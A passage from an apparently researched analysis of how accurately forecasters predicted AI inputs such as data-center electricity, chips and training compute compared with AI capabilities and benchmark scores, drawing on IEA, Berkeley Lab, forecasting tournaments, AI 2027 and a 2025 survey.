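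The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, was further off. *Powering Intelligence*, its May 2024 report, gave four scenarios in which data-center demand grew from 152 TWh in 2023 by 3.7, 5, 10 or 15 percent a year, reaching 196, 214, 296 or 404 TWh in 2030. By Berkeley Lab's figures, US data centers passed the second scenario's 2030 level in 2025 and the third's in 2026. Smith and colleagues report that EPRI's new range for 2030, published in February 2026, runs from roughly 390 TWh, close to the top of the old range, to 800 TWh.

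In 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast that data centers' power use worldwide would rise 160 percent by 2030. It later raised the forecast to 165 percent and then, in *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025), to 175 percent above the 2023 level. Growing at a constant annual rate to the original figure would have meant a rise of 31 percent by 2025, and the IEA's estimates show a rise of 35 percent.

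The table lists the forecasts by date. The figures for 2026 are projections from the latest models.

| Forecast | Starting point | Forecast for target year | Latest figures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, January 2024, world without cryptocurrency | 350 TWh (2022) | about 640 TWh in 2026 | about 560 TWh in 2026 | Almost resolved, about 14% too high |
| IEA forecast in S&P Global, January 2024, US | 200 TWh (2022) | almost 260 TWh in 2026 | 302 TWh in 2026 | Almost resolved, about 14% too low |
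| EPRI, May 2024, US | 152 TWh (2023) | 196–404 TWh in 2030 | 302 TWh in 2026 | Three of four scenarios already too low |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024, world | 2023 | up 160% by 2030 | up 35% by 2025 | Two years of data, slightly low |
| Shehabi and colleagues, December 2024, US | 176 TWh (2023) | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 302 TWh in 2026 | Within range so far |
| IEA, April 2025, world | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh in 2030 | 485 TWh in 2025 | One year of data, 2% low |
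| Smith and colleagues, June 2026, US | 192 TWh (2024) | 521–843 TWh in 2030 | – | Too early to score |

None of these forecasts has fully resolved. The forecasts for 2026 will resolve when the IEA and Berkeley Lab publish full-year estimates, though both may later revise their figures. Berkeley Lab has already lowered its 2023 figure from 176 to about 168 TWh.

### Two forecasts for 2030 that cannot both be right

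Smith and colleagues' central figure for U.S. data-center electricity use in 2030 is 649 TWh. The IEA's is 426 TWh, below the low end of Berkeley Lab's range. The IEA uses a method that Berkeley Lab developed, and the two organizations' figures for 2024 and 2025 are within 5 percent of each other.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers will ship. They also left out possible limits on grid power and supply chains, which the IEA included. Their figure may include electricity used by some chips abroad, because their data provider estimates shipments of custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, only for the whole world. They assigned all of these chips to the United States because nobody has published a breakdown. Cutting their estimate of all AI chip shipments by 15 percent, partly to allow for this, lowers their figure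 to 578 TWh, still 36 percent above the IEA's.

The 223 TWh gap between the IEA's and Berkeley Lab's US figures is larger than the 175 TWh spread of the IEA's 2030 scenarios for the entire world, which run from 833 to 1,008 TWh. Replacing the IEA's US figure with Berkeley Lab's would bring the world total to almost 1,170 TWh, well above the highest scenario. The spread looks too narrow given the IEA's own warning in 2024 that "any projections are bound to be tentative", quoted in Latitude Media's *IEA*.

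A forecast for 2028 has a firmer basis than one for 2030. Smith (2025) said in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a conference talk about the first Berkeley Lab study, that forecasts three to four years ahead can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction. Forecasts further ahead are much more speculative.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

Even someone who knew exactly how many chips companies would install could be far off about their electricity use. Berkeley Lab calculates the average power of a server from its power when working, its power when idle and its utilization, here the average share of its computing capacity in use over the year:

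average power = working power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Multiplying the average power per server by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year gives the servers' annual energy use. Multiplying that by power usage effectiveness adds cooling and losses in power equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate power usage effectiveness at 1.145 for US data centers that serve AI and 1.45 for US data centers as a whole. The IEA uses the same formula with the terms rearranged.

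Take one million H100s in 125,000 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts. Imran Latif and colleagues measured one during training in 2024 and found that it never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts. Smith and colleagues set idle power at 20 percent of the rating, or 2.04 kilowatts. If the servers spend the year training at 80 percent utilization, the calculation is:

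8.4 × 0.8 + 2.04 × 0.2 = 7.1 kilowatts per server

125,000 × 7.1 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 1.145 = 8.9 TWh

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions for the same chips. "Inference" means running a finished model for users.

| Use of the servers | Average power per server | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full rated power all year | 10.2 kW | 12.8 TWh |
| Training, 80% utilization | 7.1 kW | 8.9 TWh |
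| Inference, 20% utilization, idle power at 50% of the rating | 5.8 kW | 7.2 TWh |
| Inference, 40% utilization | 4.6 kW | 5.7 TWh |
| Inference, 20% utilization | 3.3 kW | 4.2 TWh |

The highest result is three times the lowest. Simple estimates tend to fall near the top of the table. For example, the IEA's 7.3 TWh for 100,000 Nvidia servers equals a constant 8.3 kilowatts per server, more than a training server averages in this calculation. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply 1.26 kilowatts per H100 including overhead, about a quarter more than the training row.

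Utilization during inference matters most, because Smith and colleagues expect training's share of AI servers' power to fall from about 35 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2030. It also has the least evidence behind it. In 2024, Berkeley Lab assumed 40 percent utilization for inference on the advice of industry experts. Other experts then said this was much too high, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle the rest of the time. The new assumption is that utilization will rise to only 20 percent by 2030.

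Idle power is almost as uncertain. Some experts told Berkeley Lab that operators keep inference servers ready to answer quickly, so an idle server might draw half its rated power. A hardware designer at a large chip company supported the 20 percent figure but could not say what customers do after installation. When Smith and colleagues raised both idle power and inference utilization to 30 percent, their forecast for 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh, a larger increase than in any other single scenario they tested.

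Forecasting electricity use from chip counts is also difficult. Analysts recently cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger chips that draw more power. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but not the power each one draws would have wrongly concluded that electricity use would fall sharply. The 2030 figure drops to 590 TWh if servers last four years on average instead of five, because fewer are running at any time.

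### What grid operators forecast

Utilities and grid operators must have enough power plants and lines to meet peak demand, the highest demand at any moment. Annual energy use gives only a rough idea of that peak. The IEA puts data centers' average demand at about 75 to 90 percent of their peak, based on large sites in the United Kingdom. But average demand is only about half of installed capacity, because operators keep spare equipment and fill new buildings gradually. Shehabi and colleagues used a similar ratio to convert their 325 to 580 TWh into 74 to 132 gigawatts of capacity. Treating that capacity as constant demand would double the estimate of energy use.

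In late 2025, the consulting firm Grid Strategies added up the forecasts of US utilities and grid operators and found that they expected national peak electricity demand to grow by 166 gigawatts in five years. Three years earlier, they had expected 24 gigawatts. Data centers made up about 90 gigawatts of the new total. Grid Strategies thought the data-center figure was roughly 25 gigawatts too high, based on market analysts' forecasts.

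The energy forecasts support that criticism. In Smith and colleagues' central forecast, US data centers use 415 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, which is an increase of 47 gigawatts in average demand. At the IEA's ratio of average to peak demand, that would add 53 to 63 gigawatts to the peak. The IEA's US forecast would add 26 to 31 gigawatts. Only the top of Berkeley Lab's range, where every assumption is at its highest, gives about 90 gigawatts.

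Grid forecasts can run high because developers request far more power than they will use. A developer still choosing a location may apply to several utilities for the same project, and each may count it. The waiting list of large power users at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. ERCOT's record demand is 85 gigawatts. About three-quarters of the 2024 requests were for data centers. If that share still held, and the data centers used half their requested capacity on average, they would consume about 755 TWh a year, more than Berkeley Lab's central forecast for all U.S. data centers in 2030. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centers in the United Kingdom could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand.

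Operators of completed data centers also reserve more grid capacity than they use, because capacity is scarce and they don't know how fast they will grow. They install servers over time. Some projects are never built. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion.

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia's data-center cluster and a large surrounding region, shows signs of both kinds of overcounting. The IEA notes that PJM's forecasts may include duplicate or speculative requests. PJM's latest forecast for 2026 is lower than its forecast a year earlier, although its long-term forecasts keep rising. Overcounting is expensive because PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. Prices in the last two auctions reached the legal limit, and the market's independent monitor named projected data-center demand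 as a major cause.

Forecasts can also be too low. A data center takes one to two years to build, but major transmission lines and power plants take much longer, so utilities plan several years ahead and may not yet know about a campus that will open in that time. In January 2024 the IEA expected total US electricity use to grow 1 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. A year later it doubled the rate and raised its figure for 2026 by around 100 TWh. Its *Entering the Age of Electricity* gives data centers as a major reason. The IEA's global forecast needed less correction. It had expected growth of 3.4 percent a year, and its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* reports 4.4 percent in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025.

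On-site power plants make it harder to compare forecasts with grid load. A data center that burns gas on its own land can open without waiting for a grid connection, so a forecast based on connection requests may miss it. Its consumption may also not appear in the grid's load, and a grid forecast that included it would then look too high even if the data center opened on time. The IEA expects on-site plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. Adding up the capacity of the planned plants would also overstate demand, because a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, according to the IEA's calculations.

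Electricity traders do not seem to expect all the demand implied by the Texas waiting list. In March 2026, prices for power to be delivered in northern Texas were roughly flat through 2030, apart from seasonal swings. The IEA attributes this partly to doubts that all the requested data centers will be built, and partly to the solar, wind and battery projects that developers are adding quickly in the state. Few traders deal in contracts as far ahead as 2030, so the prices are weak evidence about that year, but they suggest that traders expect supply to keep up with whatever demand arrives.

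## Whether input forecasts were more accurate than capability forecasts

There are good reasons to expect forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do to be less accurate than forecasts of inputs such as electricity, chips and money. Companies order chips and start buildings a year or more before they use them, so much of the next year's input is already under contract. Forecasters of test scores have no such orders to look at. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated future computing power by looking for bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

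Capabilities depend on compute, but also on how well training methods use it:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

To forecast capability, a forecaster has to estimate effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the estimate of each factor is typically off by a factor of 3, and the two errors are unrelated, the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power √2). The forecaster then has to guess what score that effective compute will produce. Cotra's 2020 model fits this account, because its spending forecast was close but its algorithmic forecast was far off.

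But better methods can also make up for missing compute. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still became OpenAI's flagship, because post-training had become so productive. If developers look harder for efficient methods when compute is short, errors in forecasting compute and methods partly cancel, and capabilities could be easier to predict than either one alone.

The fairest test uses people who forecast both at about the same time.

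### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same superforecasters and experts were asked to forecast both spending on AI and AI's test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
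| Record on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Record on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Record on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' capability forecasts were poor, but their spending forecast was no better. At least half of them gave no more than a 5 percent chance of a training run costing over $70 million by the end of 2024, and Grok 3 probably cost about $400 million. Judging by the probabilities they gave, spending surprised them at least as much as the average capability result did. If only models released by the end of 2024 count, their spending forecast was the better one, because the cost of the most expensive model was within their range.

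The experts did better than the superforecasters on both subjects, but this advantage was specific to AI. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The superforecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal and green hydrogen, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50.

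The superforecasters were also more pessimistic about capabilities than their low input forecasts implied. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put their figures for spending and algorithmic progress into an Epoch AI model, which gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent. For the experts, the model gave 65 percent and the direct forecast was 16 percent. Different definitions of transformative AI and doubts about the model may explain part of the gap, but it is too large for low spending forecasts alone to explain.

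*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, an outside assessment made before the spending forecast's deadline, judged the tournament's figures "much too conservative" and Cotra's "a bit too aggressive". Both judgments were correct. Inputs seem easier to forecast close to the deadline, once some of the spending is visible.

### Good scores, bad compute

The clearest counterexample is Metaculus users' July 2022 forecasts of the record scores on MATH and MMLU at the end of June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, compared them with his own forecasts. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was surprising. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but slightly more optimistic, and he rated them a little better than his.

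GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics set the MATH record. Yet in the tournament that Metaculus opened that October, the public's forecast for the largest training run of 2023 was below the compute GPT-4 had already used. Metaculus users had roughly foreseen the scores but underestimated the compute used to achieve them. The two groups of forecasters were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but their forecasts covered about the same length of time.

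When a score can rise in several ways, a forecaster can be wrong about each one and still be close on the total, as Steinhardt's account of his own reasoning suggests. For MMLU, he slightly underestimated the gain from larger models and expected improvements in prompting that the record-setting result did not use. For MATH, he listed possible improvements and thought they might add about 14 points in total. The record rose by about 18. His estimate was low partly because he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

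An earlier set of forecasts, which Steinhardt commissioned from the platform Hypermind in 2021, was far too low on the MATH benchmark. A tournament team quoted in his post gives the mid-2022 result as 50.3 percent, against a forecast of 12.7 percent. Google's Minerva model alone had raised the record from 7 to 50 percent. If Google had published it a few months later, the forecast would have been too high.

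A test's rules can affect how accurate a capability forecast appears. The record of 69.6 percent in June 2023 was set under rules that banned calculators. Soon after the deadline, a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to a result of 84.3 percent from GPT-4, but the model had used a tool for running code, which the rules did not allow. Another method would have added about 10 points, but its developers had trained on data that the rules also prohibited. A forecaster who predicted 84 percent would have scored badly despite understanding the technology quite well, though training compute has definitional problems too.

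### AI 2027 and other detailed scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The scenario included numerical predictions about compute, benchmarks and revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work by pace, where 100 percent means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted.

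They put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Compute growth was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. The capability results were weaker:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
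- METR measures coding ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. This grew at 66 percent of the pace on the graph published with AI 2027.
- AI's effect on the speed of software research scored lowest.

The graph of task lengths contained an error. Progress was at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to produce the graph, so the underlying forecast was very accurate. The 66 percent figure is still the fairer measure of what the group published, because readers in April 2025 saw the graph.

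The score for software research was 17 percent, mostly because the forecasters had changed their minds about where AI stood when they wrote the scenario, as one of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. After the scenario was published, METR released a controlled trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. A prediction is unlikely to score well if its starting value is wrong, and no one had a reliable measurement of the starting value for software research.

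Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75 percent. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100 percent, the other eight averaged 53 percent, though those eight include revenue and company valuation as well as capabilities. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

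AI 2027 is thus the best evidence that inputs are easier to forecast than capabilities, except for the size of the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no leading company had completed a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 only if GPT-4.5's compute was near the top of its estimated range. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million during 2025. A company's stock of chips follows from orders it has already placed, but how many it uses for one run is a research decision that it can change in a few months, so the largest run is harder to forecast.

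A later grading, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), narrowed the gap by putting the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had done badly, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. But progress had also picked up. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the three had expected.

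Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which its author researched and drafted with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, graded his compute forecast as on track and his investment forecast as exceeded. He also predicted that models would outperform college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, which the scorecard graded as on track, and that they would do an AI researcher's job by 2027, which it left open. The one clear miss was his claim that open models would fade, which is arguably a capability forecast because it concerned how far they would fall behind the best models.

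Cotra has also forecast both inputs and capabilities. The 2020 forecast of a billion-dollar training run in 2025 was too high by about a factor of two. In January 2026 Cotra forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March that forecast "already seemed clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One forecaster's results can't establish a general rule.

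### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 to predict that year's AI progress, and 421 responded. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The survey had no question about compute or spending, but its capability forecasts are the best ones to compare with input forecasts for 2025.

A benchmark score has no constant yearly growth factor, so the usual formula for error in years doesn't work. For a one-year forecast, the error can instead be expressed as a share of the progress that occurred:

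error in years = (result − forecast) ÷ (result − starting score)

Scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, started at 35 percent. The median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. The forecast was 20 points too low and the actual rise was 47 points, so the error was 20 ÷ 47, or 0.4 years. Negative figures again mean forecasters expected progress too soon.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error in years |
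|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.4 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |

The starting scores are those after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Four of the five errors are smaller than the 0.7 years by which financial analysts underestimated the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2025. Those analysts had company guidance and quarterly accounts, and they were forecasting a spending total, which has no ceiling or scoring rule. The survey's respondents were mostly volunteers from social media and a newsletter.

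Respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. They could add a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. For each benchmark, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the result, and the average was 81 percent. At most about 150 people gave a valid range for each question, and they were probably the more careful ones. Still, their ranges were much better than those in the superforecasters' spending forecast, where the typical 90 percent range ended far below the outcome.

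Revenue, which is neither an input nor a capability, was the largest underestimate. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the 80 percent ranges contained the result. Revenue was harder to predict than mathematics scores. The median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, that is equivalent to 0.4 years of growth, the same as the error on Cybench.

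Respondents also forecast OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 percent for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, so the average probability given to what happened was 52 percent, compared with the 9.7 percent that superforecasters gave the tournament's AI results. These forecasts were for only one year ahead, though, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

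### Putting the errors on one scale

Most of these scores cannot be ranked directly because they are in different units, such as a factor of 11 on spending, 7 percentage points on SWE-bench and a 2.3 percent probability of a gold medal. The probability also cannot be converted into an error in years, because someone who gives a 2.3 percent chance of a medal by July 2025 might expect it in 2030 or in 2050.

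Benchmark scores have a maximum, which limits how large a forecast error can be. A forecast of training compute can be too high by a factor of thousands, as an extension of OpenAI's 2018 trend was, but a forecast of 100 percent on a benchmark is only 19 points too high if the actual score is 81. Each point also becomes harder to gain near the maximum. The SWE-bench forecast of 88 percent was slightly above the 87 percent of problems that at least one of the models Epoch AI had run could solve. Allowing for this by using the logarithm of the odds instead of the raw score changes the SWE-bench error from −0.8 to −1.1 years and the other three percentage-based errors by less than 0.1 years.

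Benchmark scores can be revised and can differ by who measures them. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its review, and the test's maintainers had changed most of its tasks during the year. With the original figure, the error would be 0.15 years instead of 0.26. On FrontierMath, the starting score of 24 percent for o3 came from OpenAI, but the result came from Epoch AI, whose best measurement of the same model was 18.7 percent.

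The next table uses years as the unit for everything that can be converted. Where a source made several forecasts, the table uses the one for 2025, if there is one.

| Type of source | What it forecast | Input or capability | Years ahead | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Cost of the largest run, 2024 | Input | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Tournament experts | Cost of the largest run, 2024 | Input | 2.2 | 2.2 |
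| Metaculus professionals | Compute of the largest run, 2025 | Input | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Metaculus public | Compute of the largest run, 2025 | Input | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Individual researcher (Cotra) | Cost of the largest run, 2025 | Input | 5 | −0.8 |
| Executive (Amodei, $5 billion for one run) | Cost of the largest run, 2025 | Input | 2.3 | −2.6 |
| Trend (Epoch AI, four- to fivefold a year) | Compute of the largest run, July 2025 | Input | 1.2 | about 0 |
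| Trend (OpenAI, 3.4-month doubling) | Compute of GPT-3, 2020 | Input | 2 | −1.1 to −3.5 |
| Financial analysts | Capital spending, 2025 | Input | 1 | 0.7 |
| Company guidance (Meta) | Its own capital spending, 2025 | Input | 1 | 0.2 |
| Scenario (AI 2027) | Compute other than the largest run, 2025 | Input | 0.7 | about 0 |
| Scenario (AI 2027) | SWE-bench, mid-2025 | Capability | 0.2 | −0.5 or worse |
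| Survey respondents | Five benchmarks, 2025 | Capability | 1 | −0.8 to 0.4 |
| Hypermind forecasters | MATH, mid-2022 | Capability | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The table gives a minimum for AI 2027's SWE-bench forecast because the best score was still below 85 percent at the end of 2025. The Hypermind figure assumes that the MATH record rose evenly from 7 percent over the period, although it jumped.

At about one year ahead, the two types of forecast had similar errors, ranging from roughly zero to 0.7 years for inputs and from zero to 0.8 years for capabilities. The largest errors in the table are all for input forecasts, but those forecasts were made two or more years ahead, and none of the capability forecasts that can be converted to errors in years were made that far ahead. Comparing the average error of each group would therefore wrongly suggest that capabilities were far easier to predict.

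The measure also limits the size of underestimates but not of overestimates. A forecaster who starts from an accurate figure and predicts no change over one year is exactly one year behind. The superforecasters were 2.8 years behind on a forecast made 2.2 years ahead only because their starting point was already too low.

The rows are also not all independent tests. Better models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and Epoch AI suspects that a single underlying ability drives scores on all five benchmarks in the survey. xAI's decisions determined most of the input results for 2024 and 2025. If xAI had not built its cluster, a model such as Claude Opus 4, at about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, might have held the training compute record for 2025. The Metaculus public forecast would then have been half a year behind instead of 1.3 years.

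### Method against subject

Perhaps accuracy depends less on the subject than on the method, and people who extend trends forecast better than people who rely on judgment. The tournament seems to support this, because neither its individual participants nor their median forecast demonstrably beat the algorithm that extended current trends. Individuals also failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than that algorithm, which is weak evidence that it did better.

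However, that result is weak evidence about AI forecasts. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that predicts no change cannot have done well on the questions about an Olympiad gold medal or test scores that rose steeply, so its good overall score must have come from other questions.

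The evidence on AI itself is mixed. Epoch AI's reviewer thought that respondents had underestimated Cybench scores partly because they did not extend the trend. For FrontierMath, trends were an unreliable guide. The o3 announcement raised the record from 2 to 24 percent within about a month of the benchmark's release. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10 percent too high in an earlier version of the data. The reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50 percent and thought 75 percent reasonable, partly because of simulations based on the little data available. The crowd's final forecast of 40 percent was much closer to the result.

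The accuracy of input forecasts depended on which trend the forecaster chose. Epoch AI's trend predicted Grok 4's compute well, OpenAI's was wrong by years, and the two trends available in 2022 gave results for 2025 that differed tenfold. Judgment also mattered, because Epoch AI made one of the best forecasts on record, $380 million for 2025, by raising a much lower extrapolation.

Metaculus found that both of its combined forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines" on AI questions. This is some evidence for forecasters' judgment, but a naive baseline is easier to beat than a well-chosen trend, and Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts.

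Outdated starting figures caused errors more consistently than either method did, and they affected both input and capability forecasts. In the tournament's early stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55 percent, because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had already scored 50 percent. In 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5 percent, but Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2 percent.

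For the two money forecasts, we can estimate how much of the error came from low starting figures. The superforecasters' starting figure for 2022 was about a quarter of GPT-4's cost, which accounts for a little over half of their elevenfold error on a logarithmic scale. The survey gave respondents a combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's number from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent reached $16 billion by multiplying the survey's figure by 3.4, the same multiplication from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion and removed about half of the error.
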